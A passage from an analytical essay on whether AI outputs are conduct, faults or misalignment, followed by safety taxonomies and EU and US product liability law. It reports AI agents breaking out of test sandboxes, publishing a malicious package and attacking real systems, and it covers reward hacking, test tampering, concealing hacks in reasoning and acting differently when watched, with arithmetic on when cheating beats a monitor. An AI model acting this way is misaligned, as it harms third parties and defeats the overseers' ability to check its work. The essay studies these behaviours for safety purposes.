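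- Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, which it regulates by those norms.

A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes the bacterium's parts, including its membrane. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, regardless of what anyone thinks, and it moves itself toward the sugar. A hospital patient also benefits when a nurse turns them over in bed, but the patient has not acted, because the nurse caused the movement.

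Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. People build and maintain the models, and it is hard even to identify the supposed agent, which could be the text being processed, the network or the hardware. Nothing is at stake for a model, because people define the errors that training reduces. A model also produces output only when prompted, although the software that turns it into an agent partly overcomes this by feeding its output back to it. In their view, ChatGPT is a "library-that-talks". Its output has the structure of purposeful writing because people with purposes wrote the text it learned from.

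Part of this argument is out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros write that a model never realizes its mistakes unless someone prompts it to. In a 2026 security test, however, an internal Anthropic model realized on its own that it was attacking a real company, and it stopped. Models in such tests worked for 10 to 34 hours without human input, which also makes it less convincing to call them merely reactive. The point about self-maintenance still holds, because none of this work kept the models in existence. But self-maintenance has little to do with the programmer's complaint, since a bacterium maintains itself and cannot cheat.

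List defines an intentional agent as one that acts toward goals on the basis of beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how things should become. Trained systems could meet this standard. Some critics doubt that language models have stable beliefs, since they may give inconsistent answers to different prompts. List agrees with Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. An accurate internal representation of the world could help a model predict text, so training might produce one.

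For free will, List also requires that the agent has alternatives and that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. Researchers can test the last condition by changing what a model believes and seeing whether it then acts differently. This makes List's account the most useful of the three for classifying an output, because it concerns what explains the behavior and what the system is likely to do next.

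### When a fault is also an act

A guide dog that drags its owner into the road while chasing a squirrel has acted, and it has also failed as a guide dog. The school that trained it may have made a mistake too, but that would not change either of those judgments.

Millikan's view that intentions have proper functions of their own explains how this could apply to the shop's assistant. Suppose the assistant learned in training to form plans and follow them because following them earned rewards. If training is a form of selection, a plan to make the tests pass has the function of making them pass, and the edit fulfills it. But the assistant also has the derived function of repairing the software, and the edit fails at that. An assistant that honestly tried to repair the software but got the arithmetic wrong would fulfill neither function, but it would not be cheating.

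Some faults do mean that an output is not the agent's conduct. If a failing chip had turned the 8 into a 9, the assistant would not have edited anything. List points out that judges similarly attribute a premeditated crime to a person's free will, but not the harm that a sleepwalker causes. The Thai characters in Claude's English answers in 2025 are like the sleepwalker's harm, because a configuration mistake put them there regardless of what the model was writing about.

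A mistake in training is different, because it can give a system the aims it acts on. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training a model on tasks that rewarded cheating made it willing to do harm in simulations to get a high score. The flawed tasks are a design error, and the aims they produced explain what the model did. So a harmful output is not the system's conduct if a fault bypassed its aims, but it can be if the fault created those aims. It can also be the system's conduct in cases of misuse, since a person who gives an order and one who carries it out can both have acted.

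### How Anthropic changed its verdict

The OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 exploited software flaws to leave their security test. In its technical report, OpenAI calls their actions "unintended", which doesn't settle what the models were trying to do. Anthropic then found that its models had also entered other organizations' computers during tests, through an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake.

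Anthropic's case is useful because the company revised its classification twice in about two months. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access.

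In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry that programmers worldwide use, so that the fictional company would install it. Claude needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to find money for a phone number before it found a free email service that worked. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Claude used login details from one of them to get into a real company's database.

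Claude wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to a failure of the test setup than to a failure of alignment, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. In August, Anthropic blamed both its security and two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. It now described the models' reasoning as biased and their behavior as reckless.

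### Evidence that a system was pursuing an aim

One sign of an aim is that a system changes its methods when something blocks it but keeps working toward the same result, as Claude did with the email address. OpenAI's agents are a more striking example. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but some had read a public paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found the flag. In many cases, this reasoning led agents to keep attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the extra work could not improve their scores. The continued attacks are hard to explain without mentioning the agents' goal and their mistaken belief about how to achieve it.

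Persistence can also be misleading evidence of a plan, since a fly keeps trying different parts of a closed window without one. A language model chooses each action by continuing a text that contains its earlier actions, so it may carry on with an attack just because the text so far describes one. Anthropic gives this warning about its own experiments, which restarted Claude partway through the incidents.

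A model's apparent aim may also depend on its setup. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. If there was an agent here, it may have been the model together with its instructions and software, rather than the weights alone.

A system with aims should also respond to what it represents as allowed, forbidden or rewarded. Anthropic tested this by editing the records of the incidents and letting the models continue from there. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus continued the attack much less often. Its belief about permission apparently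 made a difference to its actions, as List's condition requires.

By contrast, clues that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, although it could recognize weaker evidence. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described only about 1% that way. Its stated belief that everything was simulated therefore seems a poor explanation of why it carried on.

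These results also need careful interpretation, because a model might stop at the word "unauthorized" only because training taught it to react to that word, much as a simple filter would. Researchers can guard against this by implying a lack of permission without using familiar warning words. They can also change what a model believes its grader rewards. A model's failure to respond doesn't rule out conduct either, since a reckless driver who ignores a sign warning of children is still acting.

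OpenAI's agents responded to the same message board in different ways. One hesitated to harm real systems, but treated another agent's "GO" post as authorization and went ahead. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". These differences could reflect different choices, as they might among people, or chance, since identical copies of a model can diverge randomly.

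The shop could also tell its assistant that a person will compare the test files with the originals, and see whether its behavior changes. An agent with something to hide may act differently when it expects to be checked, whereas a broken thermostat gives the same false reading whether or not anyone is watching. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents researched ways to alter the records of their own work because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check them. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether it was doing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that no operator would read.

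Anthropic regards that difference as small, and it could have an innocent cause. In the texts that models learn from, people admit more in private, and a model might reproduce that pattern without having anything to hide. A model that recognizes a test may also have a good reason to behave differently, since an attack on a simulated company hurts nobody. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

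The same difficulty arose after a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed that they were being tested.

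### What Claude said about its beliefs

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 what it believed by interrupting the record of the incident with questions, but the model's answers often changed when researchers challenged them. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. In 56% of the cases in which Mythos had admitted some risk, it responded to the same question by insisting that there was none. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of those cases.

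A person who talked like this would seem to be rationalizing. But the answers also fit the critics' suspicion that language models have no stable beliefs. Soon after Mythos committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers. The figure later fell almost to zero, then jumped to about 40% after the software around the model condensed the record. Such a large change after the text was shortened suggests that the belief depended heavily on the text. Random confusion, however, should sometimes have given Mythos a reason to stop, whereas its misreadings of the evidence consistently favored carrying on.

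On balance, the evidence supports treating the package's publication as conduct in List's sense, because the aim of capturing the flag explains a long series of varied actions that would otherwise be hard to understand. The evidence that Claude knew it was harming real people is weaker. Anthropic found no sign that Claude was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and its studies of the model's internal activity only weakly supported the idea that Claude was less sure than it claimed.

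Whether this was also misalignment depends on how we describe Claude's aim. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, which was to capture the flag. But it presumably meant Claude to do so without attacking outsiders, and capturing the flag by any means is a different aim. Anthropic looked in Claude's training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, so any design error remains unidentified.

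### Agency without blame

A dog that bites a visitor has acted, but we hold its owner responsible. Similarly, an output can be a system's own conduct without the system being to blame for it. List writes that people often consider free will necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, so even a model that met all three of his conditions for free will might not be to blame.

Philosophers also disagree about whether such a system could be a moral agent. Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that something can be a moral agent without free will or mental states. They separated accountability, which can justify correcting a system or switching it off, from responsibility, which can justify blame. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are not moral agents because they have no intentions of their own. She still considered them part of moral life, because people build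 their own purposes into them.

The PyPI incident somewhat challenges Johnson's argument, since nobody at Anthropic intended Claude to publish the package. But people chose to run the model without its usual safeguards and failed to check the connection. In July, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. Because it later concluded that Claude had been reckless, it had to add pre-release tests for recklessness and biased reasoning, in addition to securing its test environments.

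## Classifying specification gaming

The assistant's edit to the tax test is specification gaming. A model can learn to game a specification even if the training algorithm works perfectly, because the behavior that earns the most reward on average may not be what the developer wanted.

### Why training favors the shortcut

Suppose a developer trains a coding model on tasks that earn 1 point if all the tests pass and nothing otherwise. An honest repair passes 60% of the time. Altered tests always pass, but a monitor catches the alteration 20% of the time and gives it zero. The expected rewards are

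honest repair: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

altered tests: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

so training favors altering the tests.

The developer could add a fine. If the model loses L points whenever the monitor catches it, altering the tests earns 0.8 − 0.2L on average, which is less than 0.6 once L is above 1. That would be enough if the model had to choose one method at the start. But the shop's assistant edited the test only after several honest attempts had failed. A model that tries an honest repair first, and alters the tests only if the repair fails, earns

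0.6 + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2L).

| Fine (L) | Always repair honestly | Always alter the tests | Alter them only after an honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.52 |

With a penalty of 2 points, a model that always cheats scores worse on average than one that works honestly, but a model can still raise its expected score by cheating after an honest attempt fails. A failed attempt scores zero, so removing this incentive takes a penalty of at least 4 points. In general, if the monitor catches a share d of alterations, the penalty must be at least (1 − d)/d points. This may help to explain why the cheating that Gui observed clustered on the hardest problems, where honest attempts fail most often.

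The developer could also give some credit for admitting failure, as Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule does for "I don't know". If an honest report of failure earned 0.3 points, a penalty of 2.5 would be enough.

The monitor may also become less effective during training. If the model learns to disguise its alterations so that the monitor catches only 5% of them, the fine must rise to 19 points. A fine that large would also heavily penalize honest repairs that the monitor flagged by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 2% of them, honest repairs would lose an average of 0.38 points per attempt.

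Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, concludes that more training can make a model less safe by making it better at evading a monitor. Baum argues that such training can also teach a model to treat a safety rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what its developers want. Separate training in good behavior may not correct this, because a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to respect the rules in only one of them.

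Expected reward is only part of the explanation, because training can't strengthen behavior that a model never tries. For example, a model that never alters a test can't be rewarded for doing so.

### From a boat race to o3

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It circled there, crashing and catching fire, and outscored human players without finishing the race. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, later collected dozens of similar cases in a public list. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

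METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that specification gaming by modern language models cannot be excused as a failure of design, because these models can describe what their users want and still do something else. That excuse is easier to accept in cases like the boat agent, which had no idea what a race was and so could not have known that it was gaming one.

METR gave several models long tasks in software development and AI research. For one task, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead, it wrote code that found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring software had already computed, and disabled part of the timing mechanism. When METR asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. But on some other tasks, it reliably answered that its shortcuts were what the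 user wanted.

The rate of cheating depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, but in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Overall, cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, perhaps because o3 could read the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, which would have helped it think of shortcuts.

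Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. o3 planned to cheat in most runs even when the prompt told it not to cheat or to solve the task as intended. When the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR warns that o3 could probably see that this story was contrived, and that models may treat such tasks as games in which unusual solutions are welcome. People who tried the same tasks had a financial reason to cheat, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

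Specification gaming continued in 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* recounts two incidents from that study. An Anthropic agent used a loophole even though its instructions ruled out cheating and workarounds. An OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use certain software, then added code to erase evidence of how it reached its answer.

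### Success in training, failure at the task

The edit was a failure by the standard that matters to the customer, because the developer and the programmer intended the shop's assistant to repair software. If the assistant's purpose is instead whatever its training selected for, the edit was a success, like the boat agent's high score.

If every copy of the same weights is about equally likely to edit the test, the failure is a design error in the reward or the test environment, not a dysfunction in Floridi and colleagues' sense. The programmer bears little blame for not forbidding the edit, because forbidding it hardly changed what o3 did.

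A more serious objection to calling specification gaming a design error is that the developer may have been unable to prevent it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is no longer just a collection of local bugs, because large models work on open-ended tasks and can reason about how they are evaluated. Any practical test leaves something unmeasured, so a developer cannot rule out every shortcut.

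Still, developers can often find a better measure. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to question other models and find their hidden faults. It learned to manufacture alarming findings when they rewarded it for how worrying its findings were, and to announce conclusions it had not established when they rewarded it for finding a behavior they had planted. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and included some targets with nothing planted in them. This reward was harder to game, and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 came to match the larger Claude Opus 4.6 as an auditor.

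Under Floridi and colleagues' test of avoidability, the first two rewards were badly designed, even though Rosu and Wang could not have guaranteed that the third was perfect. The same reasoning applies to the shop's assistant. A developer can easily keep test files out of a model's reach, so rewarding a model for editing them is a design error. When a monitor detects cheating, METR recommends that the developer fix the scoring program rather than punish the model, because punishment also rewards cheating that the monitor misses.

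### Testing whether a model aims at its grader

A design error can give a model aims of its own, so the assistant's edit could also be conduct. METR's questions to o3 are weak evidence of this, because a model can recognize when asked that a plan goes against the user's wishes, even if it didn't consider those wishes when it made the plan. Better evidence would come from changing what the model believes about its reward and seeing whether its behavior changes.

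In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research measured reward-seeking in versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training.

For each version, the researchers trained two copies on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader, an automatic process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then did a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used documents because a model might treat a strange claim in its prompt as false or recognize it as part of a test.

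| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The documents may have made the models more honest, because both copies of the early version broke the promise less often after reading them. But since both copies read about honesty, this effect should largely cancel out in the difference between them.

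Training apparently made o3 more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than more responsive to whatever it read. To check this, Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences about coding style, such as which kind of loop to write, in 14 coding tests. As training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Its behavior changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

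Another experiment compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to reward-hack. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behavior by an average of 33 percentage points, and the reward-hacking version's by 86.

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. This is close to List's condition that an agent's beliefs make a difference to what it does. The definition doesn't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, but either would be pursuing an aim.

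*Why Do Models Task Game* similarly reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends on its beliefs about oversight, how capable it thinks the grader is, and whether it can earn points for partial success. A fixed habit of editing any failing test would not vary with these factors.

Other models may not develop such an aim. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers does not always produce a reward-seeker, and a finding about o3 does not establish what another coding assistant is trying to do.

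Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a possible reason for such differences. It presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo developed the framework with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It predicts that, with fixed computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. Suppose a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task, each with its own loophole. A trick that exploits one loophole can earn a reward in only 1% of attempts, but working out how each task is scored could help in all of them.

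In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to take over. The relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Olmo's result would fit this account if its training was less varied than o3's, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

The evidence supports classifying the late o3 version's broken promises as both conduct and misalignment, because the model followed the grader where it believed its developers wanted something else. It doesn't support classifying the boat agent's behavior the same way, because that agent had no beliefs about what its designers wanted. The shop's assistant could belong with either of them. Its edit to a test is certainly a failure at its intended job and probably the result of a design error, but one such edit is not enough to establish an aim.

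### Giving permission for the shortcut

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers found that when a model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it also became more misaligned in situations unlike those tasks. Telling the model during training that the cheating was allowed weakened this effect, even though the model still cheated.

One possible explanation is that a trait can spread because it accompanies a rewarded behavior, even if the trait itself earns nothing. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, applied to a trait T and a reward R, the equation says that the average level of the trait changes in proportion to

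Cov(T, R),

the covariance of the two, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. For a behavior that a model either does or doesn't do, this equals p(r − r̄), the expression for how a response's share changes in training.

The researchers tested the idea on a very simple artificial policy trained with a common reinforcement learning method. They gave its actions a trait that was correlated with their quality but was not itself rewarded. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

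A coding model might, for example, write shorter comments when it edits tests than when it repairs code. Rewarding the edits would then also shorten its comments, although the grader never reads them. The short comments would have been selected but not selected *for*, so they would have no function in Millikan's sense. The broader misalignment might have spread in the same way. If responses that cheat also tend to involve disregard for the developer's wishes, rewarding the cheating strengthens the disregard. Permitting the cheating would break that connection, because a model that takes an allowed shortcut isn't disregarding the developer's wishes.

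Researchers call the technique inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested it on Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, using training examples that all contained reward hacks. When the training prompts asked for the hack, the model hacked less and solved more problems correctly than it did after ordinary training on the same examples. Two of the four prompts left it better than before training. Four instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse, so the meaning of the added words matters.

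In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models learned to hack an arithmetic task nearly 100% of the time when their prompts contained an instruction about the loophole. The hacking almost disappeared once the researchers removed the instruction, and they concluded that the behavior depended on the prompt and was not deeply internalized.

A model may cheat more widely because it has come to classify itself as a cheat. A rugby player praised for tackling an opponent learns something different from a pupil praised for tackling a classmate in a corridor. But the experiments can also be explained without assuming that a model has any view of itself. If the prompt already makes the hack likely, training is less likely to change the weights in ways that affect other prompts. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that inoculation ties the unwanted behavior to unusual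 prompts and so separates it from the model's ordinary use.

If that explanation is right, the unwanted behavior may still be there and appear when a prompt uses the right words. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide misalignment so that it appears only when the context contains certain triggers. Højmark and colleagues likewise describe inoculation as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behavior in new situations. A developer who uses inoculation should therefore test the finished model with both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the permission.

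So a classification can affect a model's behavior if the model is trained on it. Permission also changes what the model is supposed to do in that exercise, so an edit that would have been cheating becomes a way of following instructions. By contrast, if the programmer calls last month's edit a malfunction, the assistant's weights don't change. Published verdicts could affect later models, which may train on them. Højmark and colleagues' invented documents did change what o3 did, but the size of any effect from published verdicts is unknown.

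### Silence about a shortcut

The shop's programmer might look for an answer in the assistant's written reasoning. If the assistant had written "the repair isn't working, so I'll change the test and hope nobody notices", that would be strong evidence for classifying the edit as conduct. The edit is harder to classify if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, describes a small training run that illustrates the difficulty of classifying specification gaming. The run was not part of any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training, while words associated with hacking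 became 61% less common. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run that kept the reasoning hidden, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

Suppose a model hacks 100 of every 1,000 tasks and never mentions hacking when it works honestly. At Google's first rate, from before the penalty, about 11 of the 911 solutions whose reasoning doesn't mention hacking would contain a hack, or 1.2%. At the second rate, from after the penalty, about 36 of 936 would, or 3.9%. Both figures are below the overall rate of 10%, but a reviewer who trusted these solutions would miss more than three times as many hacks after the penalty as before.

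If the reviewer already knows that the model took a shortcut, the model's silence about it is even weaker evidence of why. The model may not have recognized the shortcut as one, but in Højmark and colleagues' tests, two versions of o3 sometimes acted for the grader without mentioning it. They took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of tests and wrote about the grader in only 30–32%. Silence also doesn't establish that a model was hiding something, because a penalty on certain words makes them rarer whether or not the model wants to conceal anything.

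Developers can cause this silence without meaning to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that after such accidents, people may mistake intentional bad behavior for unintentional behavior. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning.) Penalizing only the final answer may have the same effect. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that when researchers penalized a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final answer, the model also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite Google's accident as an example of why the company does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

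The absence of a plan from a model's written reasoning is better evidence that it had none when the shortcut is complicated. METR's *june august 2025 progress report* (2025) describes experiments in which models received clues to the answers. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automatic monitor could almost always detect that use from the reasoning. Changing an 8 to a 9 takes hardly any reasoning, so the assistant could have done it deliberately without writing about it. If it had rewritten the tax software to recognize the test and behave differently for real customers, it would probably have had to work out the plan in writing, so the absence of a written plan would be better evidence that it had no such plan.

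## How safety taxonomies and the law assign the labels

Most people who have to classify an incident cannot retrain the model or test what it believes about its grader. Regulators counting incidents and judges deciding claims start from a published definition. Depending on the definition, the deciding fact may be whether a person meant harm, what the model knew, what the seller promised, or how safe the customer could expect the product to be.

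### Three safety taxonomies

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on the labor market. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* describes misuse as intentionally using a system to cause harm or for criminal purposes. Malfunctions include unreliability and loss of control. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* gives invented information, flawed code and misleading medical advice as examples of unreliability. Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control.

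"Malfunction" in this scheme means roughly "harm from the system without a malicious user". It covers both a model that invents a birthday and a system that escapes its operators, though these have little else in common. Even a system that skillfully pursued aims of its own would count as malfunctioning. The category suits a survey of risks for governments, but it gives engineers little guidance because they would need to train the first model to abstain from guessing and contain the second system.

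Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* separates risks by who intends or knows of the harm. In misuse, a user tells the system to do harm that the developer does not want. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it. The fourth category, structural risks, covers harms that arise when many people, organizations or systems interact, and that no one of them could have prevented alone. The paper separates these categories because they need different defenses. Restricting access, for example, keeps out malicious users but does not change the model's own aims.

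This scheme is more useful to an engineer but harder to apply, because someone has to find out what the model knew. When METR questioned o3 about its shortcuts, the model said that some went against the user's wishes and that others were what the user wanted. If those answers were accurate, similar shortcuts would be misalignment on one task and mistakes on another. The boat agent that circled the lagoon had no information about its designers' intentions, so its behavior was a mistake by this test, even though the same paper lists specification gaming as a source of misalignment.

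*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collects risks from existing classifications and sorts them by entity, intent and timing. The entity is whoever or whatever caused the harm, usually a human or an AI. The harm is intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. Timing records whether it occurred before or after deployment. The researchers could code 1,480 of 1,725 risks this way, and 136 of the others lacked enough information. These were general descriptions of risks. Real incidents would be harder to code because their causes are often in dispute.

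The table applies the three schemes to hallucination, specification gaming and harmful compliance.

| Behavior | Bengio and colleagues | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | *The AI risk repository* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Malfunction (unreliability) | Mistake | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| Specification gaming | Malfunction (unreliability, or loss of control in an extreme case) | Misalignment if the model knows that its developer did not intend it, otherwise a mistake | AI, after deployment, intentional only if the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal |
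| Harmful compliance, malicious user | Misuse | Misuse | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| Harmful compliance, innocent user | Malfunction (unreliability) | Usually a mistake | AI, unintentional, after deployment |

All three schemes attribute the harm to the malicious user, so none of them records that the model may also have failed to refuse. A government that counted incidents this way would classify the shop owner's fraud as misuse and might never learn that comparable models would have refused to help.

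The three schemes differ most on specification gaming. Bengio and colleagues' scheme can classify the edited tax test without evidence about the assistant's aims, while the other two require evidence of what the assistant knew or expected.

Schemes with the same headings can classify the same behavior differently. Like the MIT database, *Astra* (2026) uses timing, entity and intent, but it defines timing as the stage at which a risk originates. If training taught the assistant to edit tests, *Astra* assigns the edit to development, while the MIT database assigns it to the period after deployment. *Astra* also names the AI system as the entity responsible for failures intrinsic to the design. That may help to sort risks, but it leaves out the company that chose the design.

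*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* classifies research rather than risks, and its categories don't depend on questions about the model's mind. It separates defining a system's purpose from checking that the system works as specified. If the developer's specification was "make the tests pass", the assistant met it, and the fault was in the specification.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

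Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a system's *intended purpose* is the use intended by its provider, the company that puts it on the market. The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents establish that use, including its context and conditions. This resembles the theory that a maker's intention gives an artifact its function, except that only documented intentions count. If a company advertises a chatbot as a source of medical advice, that is its intended purpose, even if the company later says it privately meant the chatbot as entertainment.

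The Act defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Providers therefore have to plan for foreseeable misuse and cannot simply use it as an excuse. The reference to other systems matters for agents, which may read instructions that another company's agent wrote.

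A customer can also change a system's purpose. If a bank turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, the bank can take on a provider's duties under the Act. This rule is close to the idea that a system gets its function from the people who deploy it.

### Defective products in Europe

The AI Act sets duties for companies but does not give an injured person a right to compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) provides that right for defective products marketed after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the directive's preamble explains that fitness for use is not the standard.

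A camera that never takes a picture is therefore not defective in this sense, and its buyers have to rely on the law of sales. The Olympus cameras that could burn the photographer would be defective. A legal defect is closer to what Floridi and colleagues call a misfunction than to a dysfunction.

Several of the circumstances that a court must consider also figure in the philosophical debate:

- Reasonably foreseeable use counts, and the preamble extends it to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behavior of children.
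- If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts. A filter that a company sells to keep teenagers from dangerous advice could be defective because it lets the advice through.
- The arrival of a better product does not by itself make an older one defective, although it could make the older one misfunction in Floridi and colleagues' sense.

An injured person would often lack the means to prove that a language model was defective, so the directive makes this easier. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, a court presumes a defect when the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence, when the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred, or when an obvious malfunction causes the damage during normal use. The manufacturer may then try to prove otherwise.

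The presumption for obvious malfunctions fits the preamble's example of an exploding glass bottle, but it fits language models less well because their most dangerous errors can look like normal output. When Thai characters appeared in Claude's English answers, the malfunction was obvious but probably injured nobody. A fluent answer that gives ten times the safe dose of a medicine could kill someone, and the developer might reply that every model makes occasional errors. The patient's family could then use a different rule in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, under which a claimant who faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect may have to prove only that one was likely.

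### Three kinds of defect in the United States

American courts usually distinguish manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, defines them as follows:

- A manufacturing defect exists when a product departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care.
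- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and the lack of it makes the product not reasonably safe.
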